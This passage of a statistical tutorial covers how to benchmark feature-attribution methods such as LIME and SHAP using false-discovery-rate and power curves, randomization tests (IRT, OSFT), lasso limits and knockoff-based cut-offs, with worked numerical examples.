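With only one input, the FDP serves as the FDR. Method A's FDP falls from 0.33 to 0.25 when $k$ goes from 3 to 4, because the fourth feature makes the list longer without adding an error. So A meets an FDR limit of 0.3 at $k=2$, exceeds it at $k=3$ and meets it again at $k=4$. Burns and colleagues take the highest TPR among all the lists that meet the limit. Both methods then have a power of 1.00 at an FDR of 0.3, because each method's top four features include all the important ones and stay within the limit. A researcher who stopped at the first list over the limit would instead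 report 0.67 for A and 0 for B.

At a limit of 0.2, A has a power of 0.67 from its top two features, and B has a power of 0 because at least a quarter of the features in every list from B are null. The gap comes from one null feature ranking first rather than third. If an input has $m$ important features, a list with one null feature has an FDP of at least $1/(m+1)$, which is 0.25 here. A limit of 0.2 therefore allows no mistakes on an input with three important features, but up to two on an input with nine. Since a single limit can hide or exaggerate a difference between methods, it is safer to plot the whole curve or report the power at several limits.

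### The same curve as precision and recall

Precision is one minus the FDP, and recall is the share of important features found, so an FDR-power curve is a precision-recall curve with one axis reversed. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a page from a textbook on search engines, explains why such curves look like the teeth of a saw. If the next item in the ranking is irrelevant, recall stays the same and precision drops. If it is relevant, both rise. The textbook smooths the curve with interpolated precision,

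$$p_{\text{interp}}(r)=\max_{r'\ge r}p(r'),$$

which is the highest precision at any recall of at least $r$. The reasoning is that almost anyone would look at a few more results if that raised the share of relevant ones. Burns and colleagues' rule for non-monotone curves amounts to the same thing: the power at an FDR limit $q$ is the highest recall $r$ for which $p_{\text{interp}}(r)\ge 1-q$.

Search researchers also use average precision, which is the mean of the precisions at the positions of the relevant items. In the example, A has precisions of 1, 1 and 0.75 at its three important features, for an average of 0.92. B has 0.50, 0.67 and 0.75, for an average of 0.64. Average precision reflects B's bad start, which power at an FDR of 0.3 does not, but readers can't use it to work out how many important features they could get at an error rate they would accept.

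### Choices that change the curve

Averaging over inputs and pooling all the lists give the same FDR when every list has the same length, but the TPR can differ. Suppose the method selects $k=4$ features for each of two inputs. One input has a single important feature, which the method finds, and the other has eight, of which it finds four. The FDR is 0.375 either way. The average TPR is $(1+0.5)/2=0.75$, while the pooled TPR is $5/9$, or about 0.56, because pooling gives more weight to inputs with many important features. Averaging weights all inputs equally, which suits local explanations better, since each user reads the explanation of one prediction.

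The order of steps 6 and 8 also matters. Suppose a method ranks one input's features as A does and another's as B does. Averaging over the inputs first gives FDRs of 0.50, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.25 for the first four values of $k$, and the FDR only rises after that, so the power at a limit of 0.2 is 0. Finding the best cut for each input first gives powers of 0.67 and 0, which average to 0.33. Because the second calculation can use the right answers to choose a different $k$ for each input, researchers should state which order they used when they publish the figure.

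Ellinson and colleagues averaged the TPR and FDR over inputs within each run, then took the median of each separately across 20 runs. A published TPR and FDR pair therefore may not come from any single run.

#### One list length or one score threshold

A researcher can select every feature whose score exceeds a threshold, and vary the threshold, instead of using one $k$ for all inputs. Inputs that have a larger number of important features can then get longer lists. On Syn4, half the inputs have three important features and the rest have five. A method that scored every important feature 1 and every null feature 0 would have a TPR of 1 and an FDR of 0 at a threshold of 0.5. With one $k$ for all inputs, the same scores can reach a TPR of only 0.8 before null features are selected.

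A single threshold works only if scores are comparable between inputs. Suppose the explained output is a probability, $p=1/(1+e^{U})$, as in the Syn datasets. Apart from its sign, the derivative of $p$ with respect to a feature is $p(1-p)$ times the derivative of $U$. This factor is 0.25 when $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p=0.99$, so saliency scores are about 25 times smaller for the confident prediction even if $U$ responds just as strongly to the feature. A single threshold would therefore select many features for uncertain predictions and few or none for confident ones. Explaining $U$ instead of $p$ avoids this problem.

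#### Ties

When features have the same score, as those dropped by LIME do, the sorting code determines their order. If the code keeps tied features in column order, the result depends on where the researcher put the important columns. In Syn1, the important features are $X_1$ and $X_2$, so a method that scored all eleven features zero would appear perfect at $k=2$.

Breaking ties at random and repeating the sweep removes this advantage. The researcher can also calculate the average result directly. If $g$ features are tied and $a$ of them are important, selecting $j$ of them at random adds $ja/g$ important features on average.

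#### Empty lists

In a sweep over $k$, lists are empty only at $k=0$, but a score threshold can select no features for some inputs and many for others. Each empty list counts as an FDP of 0, which lowers the average. Suppose every input looks like the worked example, and method B returns its top four features for 80% of inputs and nothing for the rest. Its FDR is $0.8\times0.25=0.2$ and its TPR is 0.8. B's power at an FDR limit of 0.2 has risen from 0 to 0.8, even though a quarter of the features in each nonempty list are still wrong. Storey's variant of the FDR, which excludes empty lists, would remain at 0.25. A benchmark that uses thresholds should therefore also report how many lists are empty.

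It makes sense to leave inputs with no important features out of the TPR average, because setting their TPR to 0 would lower every method's power even though there was nothing to find. They should stay in the FDR average, where any non-empty list of selected features for such an input has an FDP of 1.

### Two rates that carry one fact

Some benchmarks skip the sweep and set $k$ to the number of important features. If an input has $m$ important features and the method finds $t$ of them among its top $k$, then

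$$\text{TPR}=\frac{t}{m},\qquad \text{FDP}=1-\frac{t}{k}=1-\frac{m}{k}\,\text{TPR}.$$

When $k=m$, the FDP is exactly one minus the TPR, because each important feature that the method misses leaves a place on the list for a null one. Ellinson and colleagues chose $k=2$ for Syn1, so SHAP's TPR of 64% there necessarily comes with an FDR of 36%. Either number can be calculated from the other, so they are not separate findings. The F1 score adds no information either, because it equals both precision and recall when $k=m$.

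Search researchers call this cut R-precision, or the break-even point. Its one advantage is that a perfect ranking always scores 1, however many relevant items there are. Stanford NLP's textbook notes that with a fixed $k$, even a perfect search engine has a precision of only 0.4 over its top 20 results if 8 documents are relevant. The textbook also remarks that it is unclear why anyone should care about the break-even point in particular. A further objection for feature attribution is that a user explaining a real model doesn't know $m$.

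### Three list lengths on Syn4 and Syn5

No single $k$ matches the number of important features in every input of Syn4 or Syn5. The table gives Ellinson and colleagues' TPR and FDR at three list lengths, as percentages, with the rates of a perfect ranking added for comparison:

| Method | $k$ | Syn4 TPR | Syn4 FDR | Syn5 TPR | Syn5 FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 3 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
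| | 4 | 90 | 12.5 | 90 | 12.5 |
| | 5 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| SHAP | 3 | 46 | 34 | 48 | 32 |
| | 4 | 60 | 35 | 63 | 34 |
| | 5 | 72 | 38 | 74 | 38 |
| LIME | 3 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| | 4 | 40 | 50 | 41 | 51 |
| | 5 | 54 | 51 | 50 | 54 |
| L2X | 3 | 27 | 65 | 35 | 53 |
| | 4 | 36 | 65 | 45 | 55 |
| | 5 | 44 | 65 | 53 | 57 |

At an FDR limit of 35%, SHAP has a power of 60% on Syn4 and 63% on Syn5, both at $k=4$. Its FDR is at least 32% at every cut in the table, so its power at a limit of 20% depends on lists of one or two features, which the table does not include. That power is at most 46% on Syn4 and 48% on Syn5, because a shorter list from the same ranking can't contain a larger number of important features.

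For a perfect ranking, going from five features to three removes all the errors. For SHAP it removes very few, and the two rates together explain why. Let $a$ be the TPR on inputs with three important features and $b$ the TPR on inputs with five. With half the inputs of each kind and $k=3$,

$$\text{TPR}=\frac{a+b}{2},\qquad \text{FDR}=1-\frac{1}{2}\left(a+\frac{5b}{3}\right),$$

which gives $b=3(1-\text{TPR}-\text{FDR})$. On Syn4, SHAP has $b=3(1-0.46-0.34)=0.60$ and $a=0.32$. Three selections can find at most 60% of five features, so SHAP's top three were almost always correct on those inputs. On the others, where the label depends on the product $X_1X_2$, about two-thirds of its selections were wrong. LIME has $b=0.60$ and $a=0$, so it made hardly any errors on one half of the inputs and almost nothing but errors on the other half. These values are approximate, since the published rates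 are rounded medians.

Shortening the lists helps neither method much because the errors are concentrated in inputs where even the top few features are often wrong. An average over both kinds of input hides this, but it is easy to check for in a synthetic benchmark by drawing a separate curve for each value of the switch. Soneson's package can split results this way by any category in the table of true answers.

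### Why power at the best cut is too optimistic

In step 8, the researcher uses the ground truth both to count the errors and to choose $k$. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this overestimates the power of the existing methods, because it assumes knowledge of the exact cut-off. Someone explaining a real model sees only the ranking. In the worked example, a user of method A couldn't tell from the ranking to stop at four features. With three features, the list would be 33% wrong, and with five it would be 40% wrong.

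Statisticians call a procedure that relies on such unavailable information an oracle. Weinstein, Barber and Candès (2017), in *A Power and Prediction Analysis for Knockoffs with Lasso Statistics*, studied one for the lasso, a form of linear regression that drops many features from the model. Their oracle uses the true coefficients to stop at the last point where the FDP is within the limit. They use it as a standard for methods that have to estimate their errors, though they say it is not a "legal" testing procedure. They compared it with a method that adds artificial features known to be irrelevant, called knockoffs. The number of knockoffs selected indicates how many of the selected real features are likely to be irrelevant.

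With independent features, the knockoff method had almost the same power as the oracle at commonly used FDR levels. But *Power analysis of knockoff filters for correlated designs* (2019) notes that knockoffs usually have less power than the lasso with an oracle threshold, and treats the oracle as a strong baseline for that reason. Both results concern methods with some way of estimating their errors, which standard LIME, SHAP and saliency lack. Users of these methods have to guess a cut-off, and the power at the best cut-off is an upper limit on what that guess could achieve.

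A sweep helps all the ranking methods in the same way, so the comparison between them is fairer than the absolute figures suggest. But it gives them an advantage over methods that choose their own cut-off. It can also inflate the results on a small benchmark, because the estimated FDR may fall below the limit at some $k$ by chance. One remedy is to choose $k$ on half of the inputs and report the TPR and FDR on the other half.

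### A limit that remains with independent inputs

When a method's curve stays well short of full power at a low FDR, correlated inputs are an obvious suspect. But research on the lasso shows that this can happen with independent inputs, and even without noise. The lasso chooses coefficients $b$ that minimise

$$\tfrac12\lVert y-Xb\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j|b_j|,$$

where the penalty $\lambda$ pulls the coefficients towards zero. At a high enough penalty they are all zero. As $\lambda$ falls, features enter the model one after another, and their order of entry is a ranking. Lowering $\lambda$ works like raising $k$ in a sweep, although features occasionally leave the model again.

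In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent features. Two hundred features had a coefficient of 4, the rest had a coefficient of zero, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. Ranking the features by ordinary least-squares coefficients put all 200 important ones first with near certainty. But over 100 repetitions, the lasso had found an average of only 32 important features when the first null feature entered, and its average FDP was 15% by the time it had found all 200.

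This happens because the lasso pulls the coefficients of the selected features towards zero, which leaves part of their effect unexplained. The unexplained part acts like extra noise. In a finite sample, some null features happen to correlate with it, and the lasso selects them. Stronger effects don't help, because the unexplained part grows with them.

Su and colleagues proved that this creates a boundary. As the number of observations $n$ and the number of features $p$ grow in proportion, with a fixed share $\epsilon$ of important features, the FDP at a TPR of $u$ cannot fall noticeably below

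$$q^*(u)=\frac{2(1-\epsilon)\,\Phi(-t^*)}{2(1-\epsilon)\,\Phi(-t^*)+\epsilon u}.$$

This is the Bayes' rule formula for the FDR, with $\epsilon$ as the base rate and $2\Phi(-t^*)$ as the false positive rate, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The value of $t^*$ depends on $u$, $\epsilon$ and $n/p$. At full power, it is the largest solution of

$$2(1-\epsilon)\big[(1+t^2)\Phi(-t)-t\,\varphi(t)\big]+\epsilon(1+t^2)=\frac{n}{p},$$

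where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. With the simulation's values of $\epsilon=0.2$ and $n/p=1.01$, $t^*$ is about 2.0 and the false positive rate about 0.046. The boundary is then 0.154, very close to the 15% in the simulation.

A different ranking can avoid the boundary. Weinstein, Su and colleagues (2020), in *A Power Analysis for Model-X Knockoffs with $\ell_p$-Regularized Statistics*, simulated 100 observations of 200 features, 20 of them important. With the FDP limited to 0.1, ranking features by order of entry gave a power of at most 0.45. Fixing $\lambda$ by cross-validation and ranking features by the size of their coefficients gave 0.95. The data and the regression method were the same, so the low power came from the ranking method.

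The lasso can also run out of power altogether when observations are scarce. Bu, Klusowski and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Trade-Offs in High-Dimensional Inference via 2-Level SLOPE*, give a case with half the features important and 0.3 observations per feature, where the lasso can find at most 36.69% of the important features at any penalty. One reason is that it cannot select more features than there are observations. *The Complete Lasso Tradeoff Diagram* (2020) expresses this as

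$$\frac{\epsilon}{n/p}\,\text{TPR}+\text{FDP}\le1$$

and places the lasso's maximum power where this line meets Su and colleagues' boundary. In Bu and colleagues' case, the FDP at that point is about 39%. Their alternative, which uses two penalty levels and applies the higher one to the largest coefficients, can get past the ceiling but still has to accept more false discoveries in exchange for more power.

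Among feature-attribution methods, these results are most relevant to LIME, whose original version uses the lasso path to choose which features to keep. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, which LIME's altered copies are not, so it gives only a rough guide. If LIME explains an input with 100 features using 100 copies, $n/p$ is 1, and a boundary of around 15% at full power is plausible when a fifth of the features matter. With 5,000 copies, $n/p$ is 50, $t^*$ rises to about 16 and the boundary is practically zero. A researcher who sees LIME level off on independent inputs can therefore rerun it with more copies to check whether this limit is the cause.

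## Comparing against methods that choose their own cut-off

Sweeping the cut-off shows how well a method ranks features, but someone reading an explanation still has to choose a cut-off. Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, describe a clinician who receives Shapley values of 0.30 for a patient's age, 0.15 for blood pressure, 0.35 for weight and 0.20 for height. Reporting only weight probably leaves out features that mattered, while reporting every feature with a positive score doesn't explain how the model decided. Sawaya (2025), in *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection*, notes that thresholding LIME, SHAP or saliency scores is practical but gives no guarantee about errors.

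Some methods choose their own cut-off and return a finished list of features. The user sets a level $\alpha$, such as 0.2, called the promised FDR, and the method is designed to keep the FDR at or below it. A benchmark checks the lists against the ground truth to measure the realised FDR, which can be higher or lower than $\alpha$.

### The Interpretability Randomization Test

Burns and colleagues proposed two such methods, both based on redrawing features from the replacement distribution $Q$. The Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT) redraws each feature many times. It also needs a test statistic $T$, which for a one-sided test is simply the output. For an input $x$ with $N$ features, the test works as follows:

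1. Compute $t=T(f(x))$.
2. Draw $K$ new values for feature $i$ from $Q$, keeping the other features as they are.
3. Run $f$ on the $K$ altered inputs to get the statistics $\tilde t^{(1)},\dots,\tilde t^{(K)}$.
4. Count how many of them are at least as large as $t$, and compute the p-value

$$\hat p_i=\frac{1+\#\{k:\tilde t^{(k)}\ge t\}}{K+1}.$$

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every feature.
6. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the $N$ p-values to get the list.

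Under the null hypothesis, the actual output comes from the same distribution as the redrawn ones, so it is equally likely to have any of the $K+1$ ranks among them. It ranks first with probability $1/(K+1)$, which is also its p-value when it ranks first. The 1 in the numerator and the denominator counts the actual output among the draws. Without it, a feature could get a p-value of zero from only a few redraws.

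In the model $f(x)=3x_1-2x_2$ with $x_1=3$ and a standard normal $Q$, about one redraw in 740 gives an output as high as the actual one. With $K=100$, the count is usually zero, so the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which

$$\hat p_{(i)}\le\frac{i\,\alpha}{N},$$

and selects the $i$ features with the smallest p-values. The reasoning is that if all $N$ features were null, about $N\tau$ of them would have p-values below a cut-off $\tau$. With $i$ features on the list, the estimated false discovery proportion is $N\tau/i$, and the rule keeps this estimate at or below $\alpha$.

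Here are the six smallest p-values from a made-up test of ten features, with $K=100$ and $\alpha=0.2$:

| Position $i$ | Redraws at least as high | p-value | Limit $i\alpha/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.040 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.089 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.099 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 40 | 0.406 | 0.12 |

The fourth p-value is above its limit, but the fifth is below its limit, so the procedure selects five features. Code that stops at the first p-value above its limit would select only three.

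The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR when the p-values are independent and under a broad class of positive dependence. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure controls it under any dependence, but divides $\alpha$ by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N$, which is about 5.2 for 100 features. A target FDR of 0.2 then amounts to running Benjamini–Hochberg at about 0.04. Burns and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg throughout because it was enough to control the FDR in their experiments.

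The estimate is calculated as if every feature were null, so it is too high whenever some features are important. With independent p-values, the realised FDR is at most $(1-\pi)\alpha$, where $\pi$ is the base rate. For $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\pi = 0.3$, the realised FDR should therefore be about 0.14, and Burns and colleagues measured 0.139 in one such setting.

### The One-Shot Feature Test

With 100 features and $K=100$, the IRT needs 10,000 redraws and as many runs of $f$ for a single input. This is affordable when $Q$ is a normal distribution. In an image experiment, though, each redraw means running a second neural network to fill in a missing patch. The One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT) manages with one redraw per feature:

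1. Compute $t=T(f(x))$.
2. Redraw feature $i$ once from $Q$, run $f$ on the altered input and compute $\tilde t^{(i)}$.
3. Record the difference $z^{(i)}=t-\tilde t^{(i)}$, and repeat for every feature.
4. Find the smallest positive $z^*$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1+\#\{i:z^{(i)}\le -z^*\}}{\#\{i:z^{(i)}\ge z^*\}}\le\alpha.$$

5. Select every feature with $z^{(i)}\ge z^*$. If no $z^*$ satisfies the condition, select nothing.

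Step 4 uses the same threshold as the knockoff method. For a null feature, the actual and redrawn outputs come from the same distribution, so their difference is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of differences below $-z^*$ therefore estimates how many null features have differences above $z^*$. Step 4 adds one to this estimate and divides the result by the length of the list.

Suppose that ten features have the differences 4.1, 3.6, 3.2, 2.9, 2.5, 0.7, 0.4, −0.3, −0.6 and −0.9. At $z^*=2.5$, five features have differences of at least 2.5 and none has a difference of −2.5 or less, so the ratio is 1/5 and the test selects those five at $\alpha=0.2$. If the fifth difference were 0.2 instead of 2.5, the four large differences would give a ratio of 1/4, which exceeds $\alpha$. No lower threshold would work, so the test would select no features even though four have large differences.

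The correct condition for implementing the OSFT is the one in Theorem 1 of the paper, given above. The pseudocode has a sign error and counts the differences with $z^{(i)}\ge -z$ in the numerator. At a positive threshold, this count includes every selected feature, so the ratio exceeds 1 and the test selects nothing.

For a two-sided test, the OSFT redraws each feature a second time and uses the resulting output $\bar Y$ as a centre, with $T(Y)=(Y-\bar Y)^2$. An actual output far from the centre in either direction then gives a large difference.

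#### When the guarantee holds

By Theorem 1, the OSFT controls the FDR if the differences $z^{(i)}$ are independent. Burns and colleagues describe this as the case of independent features, but independent features do not guarantee independent differences, because every difference involves the same actual output. If $f$ is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the other terms cancel and $z^{(i)}$ depends only on feature $i$. They do not cancel in $f(x)=x_1x_2$, where the differences are $(x_1-\tilde x_1)x_2$ and $x_1(x_2-\tilde x_2)$. If all four values are independent standard normal draws, the signs of these differences agree 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% if the differences were independent. The IRT has the same problem because all its p-values use the same $t$, although Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the FDR under some forms of dependence.

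Burns and colleagues also give a bound for tests that pool the features of many independent inputs. With at most $N$ features per input, the FDR is at most $N\alpha$. This bound is uninformative once $N\alpha$ reaches 1, although they call it slightly looser. Their image experiment pooled 222 hand-picked patches from 50 images and selected 72 at $\alpha=0.2$. The images averaged more than four patches each, so at least one had five or more, and the bound is at least $5\times0.2=1$. With 100 features per input, guaranteeing an FDR of at most 0.2 would require running the test at $\alpha=0.002$. The case for the OSFT with dependent features therefore depends on the realised FDR in simulations.

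### How short a list can be

Neither test can return a very short list at a strict level, unless the IRT uses many redraws. The smallest p-value that the IRT can produce is $1/(K+1)$. If Benjamini–Hochberg selects $i$ features, then $1/(K+1)\le i\alpha/N$, so

$$i\ge\frac{N}{\alpha(K+1)}.$$

The OSFT's limit comes from the 1 in its numerator. Even with no large negative differences, the ratio is one divided by the length of the list, so the list needs at least $1/\alpha$ features. These are the shortest non-empty lists that each test allows:

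| Test | $\alpha=0.2$ | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSFT, any number of features | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| IRT, 100 features, $K=100$ | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| IRT, 25 features, $K=100$ | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| IRT, 100 features, $K=1{,}000$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Increasing the number of redraws removes the IRT's limit, but the OSFT has no such setting. To be able to select a single feature out of 100, the IRT needs 499 redraws per feature at $\alpha=0.2$ and 1,999 at $\alpha=0.05$.

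This can make a benchmark unfair to the OSFT. Only two of the eleven features in Syn1 are important, so any non-empty list at $\alpha=0.2$ includes at least three null features and has a false discovery proportion of 0.6 or more. To keep its FDR at or below 0.2, the test must return nothing for at least two-thirds of the inputs. Its TPR then cannot exceed one-third, even if the two important features always have by far the largest differences. At $\alpha=0.05$, it cannot select anything, because the list would need 20 features. A ranking method that put the same two features first would have a TPR of 1 at any FDR limit.

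Knockoff methods have the same weakness in ordinary variable selection. *Bayesian Knockoff Filter* (2021) reports that they lose power and stability when few features are important. Using two knockoffs per feature helped when 5 to 10 features were important, but not when very few were. Barber and Candès introduced versions with and without the extra 1 in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014). Dropping the 1 allows shorter lists, but the guarantee then covers only a modified form of the FDR, which can differ considerably from the real one when the list is short. In their simulations with strongly correlated features, where both versions typically made fewer than five discoveries, including the 1 made a substantial difference. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (2022) proposes a more powerful version of the procedure, whose advantage was smaller with 30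 important features than with 10.

Pooling many inputs also helps meet the minimum, since a pool of thousands of features can easily contain 20 discoveries. Burns and colleagues pooled 1,000 film reviews, testing 95,518 words together at $\alpha=0.15$ and selecting about 4% of them. The false discovery rate guarantee then applies to the combined list, and the list for an individual review may be mostly wrong. A benchmark that averages the false discovery proportion over inputs therefore measures something the pooled test does not control.

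### Related tests and what they test

Other randomization tests use almost the same p-value formula as the IRT but test different null hypotheses. Comparing their error rates with those of the IRT makes sense only if the ground truth matches each test's null hypothesis.

| Test | Null hypothesis for feature $j$ | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| IRT and OSFT | The actual output comes from the same distribution as the outputs after redrawing $x_j$ | One input |
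| SHAP-XRT | Adding $x_j$ to a set of known features does not change the distribution of the output | One input and one set of features |
| Holdout randomization test and Semi-knockoffs | The label is independent of feature $j$, given the other features | Whole dataset |

#### The holdout randomization test

*The Holdout Randomization Test* (Tansey, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) presents a test for finding features related to a real outcome, such as the genes associated with a patient's response to a drug. The test trains a model on part of the data and measures its error on the rest. It then redraws one feature's values for all the held-out observations, measures the error again and repeats this $K$ times. To get the p-value, it counts the redraws with an error no larger than the original, adds one and divides by $K+1$. The test trains the model only once, whereas older conditional randomization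 tests could require retraining it after every redraw.

A bad model reduces the test's power but doesn't produce extra false discoveries. The test should leave out a feature that is unrelated to the label even if the model relies on it, so the test's ground truth has to come from the formula for the labels rather than from $f$.

Running the test on the outputs of $f$ instead of the labels would give nearly every feature of a trained network the smallest possible p-value, because conditional independence is false for almost all of them.

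#### SHAP-XRT

Teneggi and colleagues built a test around the individual steps of the Shapley value. For a single input, the test takes a feature $j$ and a set $C$ of other features whose values are known. It fills in the unknown features at random, once with $x_j$ known and $K$ times with $x_j$ unknown, and compares the model's outputs. When $C$ contains all the other features, this is the IRT for a single feature.

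For a model whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, they proved that the expected p-value is at most

$$1-\frac{K}{K+1}\,\gamma_{j,C},$$

where $\gamma_{j,C}$ is the average change in the output from adding $x_j$ to $C$. This is one of the terms that the Shapley value averages. At $\alpha=0.05$, the bound falls below $\alpha$ only if the change is above 0.95, and even a change of 1 requires $K\ge19$. Smaller positive changes may still be significant, but their size alone does not establish it.

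A second result covers the whole Shapley value $\phi_j$. Averaging the p-values over all sets $C$ with the Shapley weights and doubling the result gives a valid p-value for the hypothesis that $x_j$ makes no difference for any set $C$. With many redraws, the expected value of this p-value is at most $2(1-\phi_j)$, a bound that falls below 0.05 only when $\phi_j$ exceeds 0.975. A Shapley value of 0.35, like that of the patient's weight, is therefore no evidence by itself that the feature is significant. The full test is also impractical for most benchmarks because, with 25 features, it must cover 16.8 million sets per feature. Teneggi and colleagues present it as a way to understand Shapley values rather than as a new method of explanation.

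#### Semi-knockoffs

The holdout test needs separate data for training and testing, which reduces its power when data are scarce. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) avoids the split by comparing two artificial versions of a feature with each other. One regression predicts feature $j$ from the other features, and another predicts it from the other features and the label. The method turns each prediction into a replacement value by adding a prediction error from a randomly chosen observation. It then runs the trained model with each replacement and compares the losses.

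If the feature is null, the label adds nothing to the prediction, so the two replacements come from the same distribution and either loss is equally likely to be larger. If the feature matters, the label makes the second replacement more accurate, and its loss tends to be lower. A Wilcoxon test on the paired losses gives a p-value, or the knockoff threshold can turn the differences into a list of selected features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues proved that both versions control their error rates at any sample size if the two regressions are exactly right. For estimated regressions, they proved that the two distributions of losses approach each other as the sample grows, but only conjectured that the signs of the differences stay reliable enough to control the FDR.

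The method was tested in simulations with 300 observations of 50 features, each repeated 50 times. The first quarter of the features had coefficients between 1 and 2, and the rest had coefficients of zero. Neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.6, which fell with distance, so null features just outside the important block were the easiest to select by mistake. The model being explained used gradient boosting and had an $R^2$ of 0.91 when trained on all the data and 0.886 when the data were split. The holdout test had noticeably less power than the tests that used all the data. Methods that measure how much worse the model predicts without a feature tended to be too conservative to find many important features, although one of them still exceeded its error limit.

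The main results of this simulation give the type-I error, which is the false positive rate, rather than the FDR. At this base rate of 0.25, a test with a type-I error of 0.05 and a power of 0.8 would have an FDR of about 0.16. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also ran FDR experiments and reached similar conclusions. In those experiments, the knockoff threshold had more power than applying Benjamini–Hochberg to the p-values. They also studied a harder case of correlation, in which a null feature closely tracks the only important one.

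### Giving any attribution score a cut-off

Knockoffs can provide a cut-off for methods that only rank. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same relationships with the other features but no information of its own about the label. Formally, swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution unchanged. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate a knockoff for every feature without looking at the labels.
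2. Train a model on the features and the knockoffs together.
3. Run the attribution method on this model, and average the absolute scores over the dataset to get $Z_j$ for each feature and $\tilde Z_j$ for its knockoff.
4. Compute $W_j=Z_j-\tilde Z_j$ and apply the same threshold as in the OSFT.

A null feature is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. *Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs via knockoff filters and multi-criteria trade-offs* (2026) gives the conditions under which this holds for SHAP. Swapping a feature with its knockoff has to swap their scores, so the training procedure must not depend on column order and must give the same result each time it runs on the same data. The argument does not depend on how SHAP computes its scores, so a researcher can use LIME or saliency in step 3 instead. Every method then returns a list at the same target FDR, without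 using the ground truth to choose $k$.

Step 2 trains a new model with twice as many inputs, so this comparison is no longer about the original $f$. Its null hypothesis also concerns the labels over the whole dataset. Tansey and colleagues add that it is unclear how doubling the inputs affects the model's accuracy, and that every later prediction needs its own knockoffs. Keeping the original model, replacing one feature at a time with its knockoff and comparing the losses would break the guarantee because, as Reyero Lobo and colleagues explain, the result for one feature also changes when a different feature trades places with its knockoff.

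For local explanations of a fixed $f$, the reasoning behind the OSFT suggests another way. Let $a_i(x)$ be any method's score for feature $i$, and let $\tilde x^{(i)}$ be the input with only that feature redrawn. If $x_i$ itself came from $Q$, the difference

$$z^{(i)}=|a_i(x)|-|a_i(\tilde x^{(i)})|$$

is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the knockoff threshold applies under the same independence condition as before. The cost is one extra run of the attribution method per feature. It works for gradient times input on $f(x)=3x_1-2x_2$, where the first difference is $3|x_1|-3|\tilde x_1|$. But saliency gives $x_1$ a score of 3 before and after the redraw, so all its differences are zero and it never selects anything.

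Sawaya trained a network on the data and scored each feature by the derivative of the output with respect to that feature, summed over all observations. Sawaya proved that when there are many features, the scores of null features are approximately normal around zero, and used scores from separate parts of the data to set a cut-off. The guarantee is approximate and does not cover some forms of correlation between features.

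Researchers have also used knockoffs to study the internals of language models. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied them to sparse autoencoder features, which are patterns that a second network extracts from a language model's activations. At a target FDR of 0.1, the method selected 129 of 512 features as relevant to sentiment. It is hard to check whether the actual FDR stayed within that target, because the truly relevant features are unknown and the knockoffs relied on a normal approximation.

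### Curves for rankings and points for promises

A plot already used in genetics can compare both kinds of method. It shows each ranking as a full curve of TPR against FDR and adds a point for each target FDR, placed at the FDR and TPR that the method achieved. *benchmarkR* (Zhou, Law and Robinson, 2015) added such points to performance plots to show whether methods achieve their target FDR. *iCOBRA* (Soneson and Robinson, 2016) offers the same kind of plot and also computes top-k sweeps.

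Gilis, Vitting-Seerup and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *satuRn* to compare six tools that look for changes in how cells splice genes. Each curve has circles at target FDRs of 1%, 5% and 10%, and a circle is filled only if the actual FDR is no higher than the target. Most of the tools exceeded their target FDRs, which the curves alone would not have shown.

Slightly exceeding the target FDR matters less if the method finds many more true positives. In *Swimming downstream*, one tool had a realised FDR of 12% at a target of 10%, or two extra false positives per 100 reported genes. Tools that exceeded their targets sometimes gained a lot of power by doing so. An empty list meets any FDR target but finds nothing, so a point's height (true positive rate) matters as much as its horizontal position (realised FDR).

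The plot allows two comparisons with a ranking method, and they can disagree. Suppose a test set to keep the FDR at or below 0.2 has a realised FDR of 0.12 and a TPR of 0.60, while SHAP's curve reaches a TPR of 0.55 at an FDR of 0.12 and 0.65 at 0.2. The test has the higher TPR at the same realised FDR, so it separates important features from null ones better at that point. SHAP has the higher TPR when both methods are held to the limit of 0.2, but only because the sweep used the ground truth to find its best cut-off. A user of the test gets a TPR of 0.60 just by setting the limit to 0.2. Burns and colleagues reported curves for all the methods and a separate table of what their two tests achieved with the FDR limit set to 0.2.

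To plot a curve for these tests as well as points, a researcher can rank features by the IRT's p-values or the OSFT's differences and sweep a threshold along the ranking. The IRT needs a large $K$ for this, because otherwise many features may tie at the smallest p-value.

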